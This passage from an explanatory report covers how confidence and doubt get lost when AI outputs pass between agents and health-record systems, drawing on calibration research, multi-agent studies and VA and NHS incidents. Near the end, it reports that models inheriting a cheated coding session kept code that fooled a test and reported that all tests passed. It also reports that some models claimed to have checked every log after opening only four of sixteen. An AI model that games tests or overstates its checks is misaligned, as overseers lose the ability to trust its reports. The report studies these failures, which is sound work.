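That result may not carry over to other work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six leading labs on questions with the evidence buried in other material. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 came with a confidence of about 80 or more out of 100, so a threshold at that level would have let most of the errors through. These figures do not show how many correct answers had equally high scores.

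In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five of six models gave no useful information about which of their answers were right. Confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so a score mostly showed which model had answered. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found a strong link between confidence and accuracy across its question sets, so scores can be informative. But pooling several models or tasks can make the scores look more informative than they are for any single model or task.

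Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested five decision models, a newer type of model meant for automatic decisions. These models choose a verdict from a fixed list and give a probability for each option, which vendors present as a measure of certainty. On 9,852 texts, the models were generally overconfident, and their scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well. One model, jev, had a balanced accuracy of 83% at spotting claims that conflicted with a source, but 62% at spotting failures to follow instructions.

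Liu and colleagues wanted each model to pass its least certain cases to another model. They set a separate confidence threshold for each one because a single threshold would have made some models pass on a much larger proportion of cases than others. Separate thresholds give each model a sensible workload, but they don't make a confidence score of 0.9 from one model equivalent to 0.9 from another.

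### What readers take "likely" to mean

A system that converts words to numbers needs a number for each word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a probability on eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the rest, models tended to give higher numbers than people did.

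The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%, so few may mean 37%. A program that replaces "possible" with 0.37 hides this disagreement.

Petridis and colleagues also had models turn a number into a word and then, in a separate request, turn the word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for Mistral 7B. Always answering 50 would give an error of about 25. Each model converted its own words back into numbers, and the error could well be larger when a different model does this.

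A model's definition of a phrase may also differ from how often the model is right when it uses that phrase. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a number to each of GPT-4o's phrases based on whether its answers to science questions were correct. The fitted value for "very likely" was 0.36, while people read the phrase as 0.85. For "almost certain", the fitted value was 0.68, while people read it as 0.92.

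The general finding is plausible, but the individual values look unreliable. "Likely" got exactly zero, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all got the same value, perhaps because GPT-4o used some of these phrases only a few times. On the same set of science questions, values fitted to one model worked fairly well for others, though not equally well. These numbers are therefore not reliable enough to copy into a conversion table, and a table of how people read these phrases can't safely replace testing the model.

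The confidence people read into an answer also varies by language. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that an AI-written answer seemed to express. The two figures were 22 to 29 points apart on average, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher confidence to the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers assigned lower confidence to the strongest statements. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so its choice of phrases may explain some of these differences. Even so, if a service uses one English conversion table for all its customers, the table will probably be wrong for some of them.

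Different readers also take an unhedged claim to mean different things. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret scientific claims that don't specify how many cases they cover.

### When a number replaces a reason

A calibrated confidence score can be enough if the receiving software has one decision to make, such as whether to accept a record or send it to a person. A score is also better than "probably" for ranking thousands of records or comparing expected costs. But a caveat often includes the reason for doubt, and that reason determines what to do next.

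Du and colleagues' list of cues includes "degraded by motion" and "too small to characterize". Suppose a program converts three doubtful findings into the same score of 0.5:

| What the report contained | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The patient moved and blurred the scan | Repeating the scan now |
| The nodule is too small to characterise | Scanning again in a few months |
| Pneumonia and an embolism both fit | A CT scan that would show a clot |

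A receiver that has only the 0.5 can send all three patients for review, but it can't choose the test. The third case also loses the connection between the two diagnoses. If the record lists each at 0.5, a program that treats them as independent will calculate a 25% chance that the patient has both and a 25% chance of neither, but the physician may have meant that the patient has exactly one of them.

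A single probability also can't replace a conditional forecast. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the wind over Oslo stays southerly, and that the city reaches 30 °C with a probability of 95% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The overall probability of reaching 30 °C is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 80%, which is the right number to send in the evening. If the wind turns north overnight, a system that received the condition and both probabilities can lower the chance to 20%, but one that received only the overall probability will keep using 80%, even if it has a live feed of wind data.

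Finally, the receiver has to apply the score to the right statement. Suppose a model that extracts diagnoses from medical notes finds the words "possible pneumonia" and outputs `{"diagnosis": "pneumonia", "confidence": 0.99}`. The score may be perfectly calibrated as the probability that the diagnosis appears in the note. If a hospital program treats it as the probability that the patient has pneumonia, the patient's record will look more certain than it would have without a score.

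## What happens to errors and doubts along a chain of agents?

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. Agents increasingly work in chains, where one plans, another searches, another writes and another reviews, each working from the previous one's output. Each added step is another place where an error can occur, and an early error can affect the steps after it.

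### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a job has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and the job succeeds only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, so that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

```
no checks                           0.95^10  ≈ 0.60
half of each step's errors repaired 0.975^10 ≈ 0.78
```

Four jobs in ten fail, although every step looks reliable. In the second line, a check after each step catches and repairs half the errors. This cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 2.5%, but about two jobs in ten still fail.

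Errors in real systems are often not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. Suppose nine jobs in ten are easy, with 99% reliable steps, and one in ten is hard, with 59% reliable steps. The average step is still right 95% of the time, but about 81% of jobs now succeed, because most of the errors fall on the few hard jobs, which would have failed anyway.

A check is less useful when it is likely to repeat the mistakes it is meant to catch. If the same model does the work and checks it, it may misunderstand the request in the same way both times. Suppose four out of every five errors are of this kind and the check misses them all, but repairs half of the rest. Each step is then 95.5% reliable and 63% of jobs succeed, so the check adds three percentage points instead of eighteen.

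A reliability figure for one step also usually assumes correct input. An agent that receives the wrong customer number can do its part perfectly and still change the wrong account. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that tests of separate components miss such effects. They imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier reports a mental health crisis, and the exchange ends with a formal report on the employee. The classifier probably made an error, but the later components processed its output as designed.

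### What survives repeated copying

The calculation treats each step as right or wrong, but a message can also lose a little at every handoff. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) has a simple formula for this. One agent's vote leans towards the right answer by some amount, and each of L handoffs preserves a share γ of that lean:

```
lean at the end = γ^L × lean at the start
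```

If each handoff keeps 90% of the lean (γ = 0.9), 35% of it remains after ten handoffs. If γ is 1, none of it is lost, however long the chain is. The formula covers chains that only pass information on. The paper concludes that a longer chain helps only if some steps add new evidence.

How accurately models copy depends on the model and on what it copies. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on work briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, such as a task's owner, a quantity or a deadline. Models restated the whole brief six times in a row, seeing only the previous message each time. With a strong commercial model, at least 97% of the facts were recoverable at the end in all five message formats, compared with 61% to 82% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model.

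Format mattered a lot for the small model. It lost a fifth of the facts when it first turned a brief into JSON, but fewer than five percentage points more over the next five messages. When it wrote free prose, it lost about 22 points over the same number of messages. Zeng suggests that a fixed set of fields gives each fact a stable place. The strong model didn't need fixed fields. When told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word, it preserved everything in ordinary prose, and its messages were about a quarter shorter than the JSON ones.

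Agents that copy messages accurately also copy the errors in them. In the small model's chains, Zeng replaced a task owner's name with a wrong one after the third message. Three messages later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, though it did not cause errors in the other facts. No agent could have corrected it, because nothing else in the brief implied the right name.

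Zeng's briefs contained names, numbers and rules, which are easy to recognise as important. Hedges survive much less often. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes a chain of 100 AI rewrites that kept places, organisations and central figures but quickly dropped hedges and quotations. When the researchers then asked the model to present the result to a human reader, it restored almost none of the lost elements, and the average number surviving rose only from 8.7 to 8.8.

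These changes don't cancel out either. The repeated medical paraphrases that Belem and colleagues collected grew more certain, but the share of sentences that sounded less certain than the original stayed roughly flat, below 15% for four of the five models.

Some older experiments found much larger losses of fact. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models rephrased a document up to 100 times, with instructions to preserve its full meaning. They lost facts steadily, and a chain that mixed Llama, Mistral and Gemma models did worse than a chain with only one of them. Few real systems rewrite anything 100 times, but Zeng also cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over only five stages. Zeng attributes the larger loss in that study to the task, because agents in such pipelines transform the content, while the models in Zeng's relay only had to restate it. This is plausible,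 though the strong model's recall in the relay changed by less than two points when it also had to analyse each brief before passing it on. Real agents summarise, select and combine, which is harder than either version of Zeng's task.

### The same query from a firm choice and a near-tie

Some doubts never appear in the message at all. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, imagine an agent that must choose one of three search queries:

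| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm choice | 95% | 3% | 2% | Query 1 |
| Near-tie | 36% | 34% | 30% | Query 1 |

The search engine receives the same text in both cases. The usual measure of how widely probability is spread over the options is entropy:

```
H = −sum of p × log2(p) over all options
```

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability. Here it is 0.33 bits for the firm choice and 1.58 bits for the near-tie, which is almost the maximum for three options. Once the agent has sent Query 1, the receiver gets only that option, so the entropy is zero in both cases.

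Shi and colleagues call the overtrust that can follow "confidence laundering". A tool call with all its arguments looks ready to run, and a filled JSON field looks as if someone has checked it, so the receiver relies on the decision more than the agent's own probabilities justify. Query 1 may well be the best of the three, but the receiver still misreads the output if it treats a narrow preference as settled.

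In another of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent tells the next agent that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. This summary is already misleading when the first agent sends it, and it gives the next agent no reason to ask which composer the user meant.

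The receiver can still estimate for itself how doubtful an output is. Shi and colleagues use a short proof to distinguish this from inheriting the sender's doubt. If the sender can produce the output y from either a firm choice or a near-tie, any score g(y) that the receiver calculates from y is the same in both cases. The receiver therefore cannot tell which case it has, however carefully it studies the query.

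The proof is sound but applies only to a receiver that sees only the output. The next agent often has the user's question and the search results as well, and it may notice the second composer or run another search. A new estimate of uncertainty can even be better than an inherited one, because a confidently wrong upstream model passes on no doubt. But the receiver can't tell from the output which alternatives the first agent nearly chose.

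To test the idea, Shi and colleagues used Qwen-1.5B, a model about as small as Zeng's weak one, on questions that require facts from several sources. The model wrote a search query, read the results and answered. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each question and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers were spread over many groups, they labelled the question as uncertain. A separate program then had to predict this label from different kinds of handoff:

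| What the first model passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and part of the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that the program ranks an uncertain case above a certain one, so guessing gives 0.5. The internal state is the set of numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

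The AUROC figures show a clear ranking, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In the paper's breakdown by difficulty, 77% to 82% of questions counted as uncertain. If the same cut-off applied here, a program that always answered "uncertain" would be right about 79% of the time, matching the written description and beating the score.

The comparison also measures only whether the program could detect the doubt, not whether the doubtful answers were wrong or what a receiving agent would have done about them. Shi and colleagues report separately that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every receiving model they tested. This suggests that receivers respond to such a signal, but a less confident agent doesn't necessarily make better decisions.

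The experiments come from a position paper, so they mainly illustrate an argument. They use a small model because it was confident on some questions and uncertain on others, and the paper notes that a stronger model might give stable answers to many of these questions. The results show that a handoff can lose doubt that the model's internal state still contains. They provide little evidence of how often this happens in current agent systems, or how many errors it causes.

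### A score, a written explanation or an internal state

A score leaves out the alternatives. It also leaves out the reason for the doubt, as with the three medical findings that all became 0.5. In a written explanation, an agent could say that the film had two composers, but this takes more text, and later agents may shorten it or drop its hedges. An internal state can hold more of the original doubt, but people can't read it, and only a receiver built for it can use it.

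A doubt can change meaning as it passes along the chain, whatever form it takes. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), therefore uses a notation that records how strong a doubt is, what it is about, which decision it serves, where it is available, whose doubt it is and who acts on it.

In their example, an employee asks an assistant whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop under the travel budget policy. The system first uses the model's confidence in its draft answer to decide what to do with the draft. The employee then sees a warning that the policy passages on contractors seem incomplete, which means there may not be enough information to decide at all. If the system had displayed the model's confidence score instead, the employee could easily have mistaken it for the chance that the exception was allowed.

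Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, went further than the earlier position paper and measured how many answers were right after the handoff. Their method, also called LProp, works as follows:

1. A first agent reads some private evidence, such as the first third of a passage, and gives each candidate answer a probability.
2. It passes on the candidates, their probabilities and a compressed part of its internal state for each one.
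3. A second agent receives new evidence, such as the rest of the passage, but never sees the private part. A small trained network uses the new evidence to revise the probabilities.
4. The candidate with the highest probability becomes the answer.

In one statistics question, the first agent gave answer D a probability of 92% and the correct answer, B, 5%. The probability of B rose to 77% after the second agent received a worked derivation, and to 87% after a check of the derivation. The researchers picked this case afterwards as an illustration.

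They also compared different handoffs using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Questions | First agent alone | Probabilities only | Text summary | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, about a passage (1,000) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| Yes or no, needing several facts (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| Maths (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
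| Open questions across articles (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

This is good evidence that passing work between agents can raise accuracy when the second agent has something new to add. With full LProp, the total number of correct answers rose from 1,548 to 1,751 out of 2,306. On the passage questions, LProp corrected 182 wrong answers with the new evidence but also turned 51 right ones wrong.

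All the receivers saw the same new evidence, so the large gap between probabilities and text suggests that the content of a handoff matters more than a number attached to it. The text summary, of at most 128 tokens, accounted for 168 of the 203 extra correct answers. It was written to summarise the private evidence, not to report doubt, so its success may show that a receiver benefits most from seeing what the sender saw. The internal state beat text by 35 questions in total, a small advantage but consistent across the four sets.

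Shi and colleagues also compared LProp with four earlier methods of tracking uncertainty, using two models and the same four kinds of question. LProp had the best answers in all eight combinations of model and question type, by 0.3 to 12 points. It used 61% fewer tokens on average than AUQ, a method in which the agent writes down its confidence and the reasons for it, and reconsiders when it is unsure. But the researchers trained LProp on 512 to 4,096 questions for each task, which gives it an advantage over a method that works by prompting.

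Its practical limits are serious. The developer needs access to the model's internal state, which companies rarely give to customers, and the trained parts don't transfer from one model to another. The second agent can also choose only from the first agent's candidates, so if the right answer to an open question isn't among them, new evidence won't lead the agent to it. For a system that combines commercial models from several companies, passing text between agents is the realistic option.

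*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes information that a message leaves out from information that the receiver gets but fails to use. In its artificial tasks, one compact message could work as well as a series of questions and replies, but models sometimes struggled to use messages that contained everything they needed.

### What failed runs have in common

Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the best-known classification of failures in agent teams, in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 run logs from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of MAST's three groups for a set of just over 200 logs: 42% for specification problems, 37% for misalignment between agents, and 21% for verification problems.

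The 37% is not an estimate of how often agents misread each other. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the group as including conversations that restart, agents that drift away from the task, and agents that ignore what another agent told them. Misread handoffs can also be counted in the verification group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that gave a confident probability although its later stages had never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper classifies this as inadequate checking, but it is also a clear case of confidence laundering.

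The shares may differ for agents that belong to different companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST came from systems whose agents shared a workspace. When each agent has its own private information, some MAST failures, such as a lost conversation history, do not arise, and others become more severe.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Zeng's results suggest that better models solve much of the copying problem, but they have not reliably solved the checking problem.

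### Nine agents that check less than one

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a project-manager agent divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both with the data provided, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points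 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Stronger models do not always make worse teams. In a second job, the agents had to write a program that recommends news articles, with one goal for limiting misinformation and another for the number of views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

To find the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. On the sepsis job, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams after adjustment for differences between models. After further adjustment for testing, discovery and repair, the gap shrank to 4 points and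 was no longer statistically significant.

Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. Each programmer received instructions for one part, and some noticed a harmful result but left it alone because it was outside their part. The project manager handed off all eight parts but made no agent responsible for the combined program.

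The explanation is weaker for the news job, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The gap also reflects which of two conflicting goals a program favoured, not how well the agents wrote it. For example, a team that misses more sepsis cases also spends less money. The researchers use the single agent's choice as the standard because they think it reflects how a fully informed decision-maker with sound values would approach the trade-off.

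Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis job with the two strongest models. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone. Even with this remedy, Opus 4.6 teams were still 8 points behind on the news job. The study tested only Claude models.

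### Inheriting work and reporting on it

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including several of the newest, on tasks each could solve alone when given all the facts. In one group of tasks, a teammate had the fact that decided the answer but didn't realise it mattered. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests by asking for the missing information. Messages between agents help here, because without them the model would have to guess.

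When the same five models took over a session in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record, they passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In 44 of their 56 failures on coding tasks, the finished code still contained the cheat. One session included a line that returned a wrong answer for a single input, so that the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 described the test as a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. The report was accurate about the tests, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that the code worked.

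Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed helped much more with one kind of cheat than another. Edited test files survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, while code written to fool a test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.

Wu and colleagues also asked models to review the work of larger teams, in which one member had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden edit. They counted a false all-clear when a model opened only some of the logs, did not report the deletion, and still made a claim about every log. With up to four teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never did this. With sixteen teammates, they did it in 74% of runs, compared with 6% for Gemini 4 Argon.

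The two Claude models could recognise the problem, since the leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, but the Claude models had not opened enough logs. In one run, Opus 5.5 read four of the sixteen logs and then described what "every branch" contained. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen in every run, so the same claim from either of them would have been based on a full check. A receiver with only the report could not have told whether the model had read four logs or all sixteen.

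## What do failures in health record systems show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments. Failures in working systems are harder to study because someone has to notice them, trace them to a cause and publish the result. Public hospitals are one of the few places where that happens. Two of the most detailed cases, neither involving AI, come from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces.

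### How records move between systems

When one hospital's software sends a diagnosis to another's, it usually includes a code from a shared dictionary, so the receiver doesn't have to interpret the sender's wording. SNOMED CT has codes for diagnoses and symptoms, LOINC for laboratory tests and other measurements, and RxNorm for drugs. Identifiers similarly specify a particular person or thing, such as a patient, an order or a clinic.

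FHIR, the exchange standard with the optional field for "provisional" diagnoses, packages codes and identifiers into units called resources. Brens, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins*, define a minimal record with four kinds: a Patient, Conditions such as diseases, Observations such as test results, and MedicationRequests, which are prescriptions. Each of the last three points back to the patient. Much simplified, a Condition might look like this:

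```
{"resourceType": "Condition", "subject": "Patient/123",
 "code": "44054006", "verificationStatus": "confirmed"}
```

The code in this entry means type 2 diabetes in SNOMED CT. A program can use the entry to invite patient 123 to an eye screening without anyone reading it, and codes exist largely to make this possible. But a wrong code is usually a valid code for something else. Most people can work out what "diabtes" means, but a program that receives the code for asthma will record asthma.

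### Eleven thousand orders in a queue nobody watched

In October 2020 the VA switched its hospital in Spokane, Washington, to new record software from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. The VA inspector general's report *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) describes what then happened to some of the doctors' orders.

A doctor who ordered a scan or a follow-up appointment had to pick a location from a drop-down list. Each type of order worked only with the locations that Cerner had linked to it, but the list also included unlinked locations. If the doctor picked one of these, the software showed the order as successful but put it in the "unknown queue", and the clinic never received it. The hospital's staff could not see the queue and did not know that it existed.

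The location field was a closed list, and the order form treated every value on the list as valid. The doctors then misread the form's response, taking "accepted" to mean "delivered".

Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported missing orders after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021 the total was over 11,000, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services. Other Cerner customers had been discussing problems with the unknown queue on a user forum since at least 2014.

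VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and counted 149 adverse events:

| Harm | Events | The VA's definition | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | A permanent decrease in the body's functioning, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | A homeless patient at risk of suicide got no follow-up appointment and later called a crisis line, holding a razor |
| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | A patient with swollen legs never got compression stockings and needed urgent care |
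| Minor | 95 | No injury, no longer stay and no higher level of care | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for a clinic appointment |

By the VA's own definition, 95 of the 149 events involved no injury. The counts come from the VA, and the inspector general did not check them independently. In the suicide case, the psychiatrist had asked for an appointment in four weeks, and the patient called after six weeks and went into hospital. An appointment would have given the psychiatrist a chance to see the crisis coming, though it might not have prevented it.

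Donald Remy, then the VA's deputy secretary, accepted both of the report's recommendations but disputed much of its account. He described the queue as a deliberate safety net for orders that the software couldn't deliver, and said that orders mostly go unfilled through human error, such as typing mistakes. VA OIG replied that the VA's old software warned the doctor about an invalid order and would not let the doctor sign it. Engineers say that software fails closed when it stops or asks after a check does not pass. The reply is convincing because a doctor who picks a location that the software offers and then sees the order appear to succeed has little chance of noticing a mistake.

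Remy also argued that the radiology orders should not count as unfilled, since they came from walk-in patients and clinicians had created them by mistake. The inspector general kept them in the total because staff still had to deal with each one. Even by Remy's count, more than 2,500 orders went unfilled.

They also disagreed about what the VA had known. Remy cited meeting minutes from January 2020 and a workshop held before the switch. The VA leader who had supposedly approved the queue and that leader's supervisor both told inspectors they had not known about it at the time. The inspector general found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA information it could act on.

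Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the list in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022, but orders still got into the queue. On 23 June 2022 the official in charge of the new software told inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. That morning the inspectors had found 522 across six medical centres. The report treats this as a contradiction, but Remy's letter gives 28 as the average for the Spokane hospital alone. Both numbers may be right, in which case someone quoting the 28 left out that it covered only Spokane.

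According to Remy, hospital leaders in the region opposed removing the queue, which they found useful once they knew how to use it. That is plausible, since a place for undeliverable orders is a good idea if the sender hears about the failure and somebody checks the queue every day.

### Wrong drug codes that outlived the repair

Some VA hospitals used the new software while the rest kept the old, and both needed to know which drugs a patient was taking. The new sites sent this information to a central database, the Health Data Repository, and the older sites read it from there. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), which began as an inspection of a prescription backlog in Columbus, Ohio, found that the older sites had been receiving inaccurate drug and allergy information from the new ones because of a software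 coding error. Healthcare IT News' *OIG flags active medication list issues in VA EHR* explains that the identifiers for certain prescriptions became wrong on the way to the repository.

The older hospitals' software used this information to check for allergies and dangerous drug combinations. As an invented example, suppose a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and its identifier changes in transit to that of a harmless skin cream. If a doctor at one of these hospitals then prescribes ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin, the software compares ibuprofen with the cream and finds no conflict. The check works as designed, but the doctor sees no warning, just as they would if the patient were safe.

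The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2025), the printed record of a February 2024 hearing, includes an account of a veteran in a residential treatment facility whose medicine appeared as inactive. Staff repeatedly refused to give it. The veteran took five days to convince them, and by then needed to go to an emergency room.

David Case, the deputy inspector general, told the hearing that inspectors believed nobody had tested whether drug and allergy data were still accurate after they reached the repository. Tests at the new sites could not have found the fault, because the identifiers changed after they left those sites.

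Case's figure of about 250,000 potentially exposed veterans counts everyone who, by September 2023, had a drug order or a drug allergy in the new system. Only those who also went to an older site were at risk from the error, and the figure does not show how many of them came to harm. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Matthew Rosendale, first said that the problem "may affect" at least 250,000 veterans. Shortly afterwards in the same speech, he dropped the hedge, without any software involved, and said that 250,000 veterans "have been having these problems".

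An update in April 2023 corrected the underlying error but left the wrong entries in the repository. Rosendale accused the VA of waiting for the prescriptions to expire so that the bad data would drop out. Meanwhile, the VA told older sites to check these patients' drugs by hand. Case warned that the manual checks were complex and relied on the vigilance of pharmacists and other staff. Case also said that the VA had not told the patients about their individual risk and, as far as inspectors could see, had not done enough to tell the doctors at older sites.

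Between November 2024 and August 2025, the inspector general closed all nine recommendations as implemented. The one on notifying patients closed on 7 November 2024, and the one on correcting the stored data closed on 6 February 2025, 22 months after the software fix. A third, on reviewing whether patients had been harmed, closed in May 2025. Closure means the inspector general accepted what the VA had done, but it does not show what the review of harm found.

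### A letter from "Health Hospital"

In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London got an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025) saw the man's records and reported the case in the *Fortune* article *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

The day after opening the letter, the man went for a routine blood test, where a nurse asked about the diagnosis and looked through his history with him. It contained a summary marked as generated by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps doctors' practices process incoming documents. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the date of the summary, but the summary did not mention it. Instead, it described him arriving with chest pain and shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines, with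 doses. The source document supposedly came from "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in Health City.

The summary was therefore already wrong before any other system received it. The address looks like placeholder text, so the tool may have reproduced a sample letter, but this is a guess. Anima did not answer *Fortune*'s questions.

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), called it a "one-off case of human error". By his account, a member of staff noticed the mistakes and started to correct them, but got distracted and saved the original version. Noble added that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person has to review every document. This explains how the false summary got into the record, but not why the tool wrote it. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

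The invitation presumably followed from the saved diagnosis, though nobody has published the steps in between. If so, the screening service responded correctly to a record that listed diabetes. There may still have been a misreading in addition to the invented diagnosis. Annie's output was a draft for somebody to check, but once the wrong version was in the record, other systems treated it as already checked.

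A program could have stopped this summary with a simple check of the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals, but the same false diagnoses would have passed that check if the summary had named a real hospital.

### What AI scribes put in the note

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, which a clinician then signs. Doctors later rely on these notes, and other software may turn them into letters or codes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of these, 57 were conversations between real British clinicians and actors, 45 came from a set of US clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each suspected error that looked important, and a third model decided when they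 disagreed.

Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Many of the surviving errors turned something tentative, planned or second-hand into a fact:

| In the consultation | In the note | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| A test still to be arranged | A test already done | 32 |
| Alternative treatments | Prescriptions or orders already issued | 14 |
| History taken remotely | Findings from a physical examination | 42 |
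| "Yesterday" or a similar phrase | A calendar date | 44 |
| Swelling or redness | A denial of swelling or redness | 16 |

(One error can appear in several findings. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.)

These are upstream errors, since the note is wrong when the scribe produces it, but they are easy to confuse with later misreadings. In one consultation, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. A program that reminds staff about outstanding tests would omit it. In another consultation, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so an allergy check working correctly could later warn them against a drug the patient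 needed.

Some of the findings result from the test's design. The scribes had no access to patient records and worked out dates from the day the researchers played the recordings. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. But the invented identities also show that a scribe may make up a fact it lacks. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note gave the name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

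The 31.3% depends heavily on how strictly the reviewing models judged. When Fox and colleagues rechecked 1,295 of the candidates with one of the models, it upheld 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the rechecked notes had an error. Two clinicians who judged samples of the findings upheld 32 of 33, but they also upheld all 13 of the rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict standard leaves out many real errors, or clinicians who are asked to check a possible error tend to agree that it is one.

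The figure also does not show that scribes do worse than doctors, because the study did not examine doctors' notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes, but also in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits.

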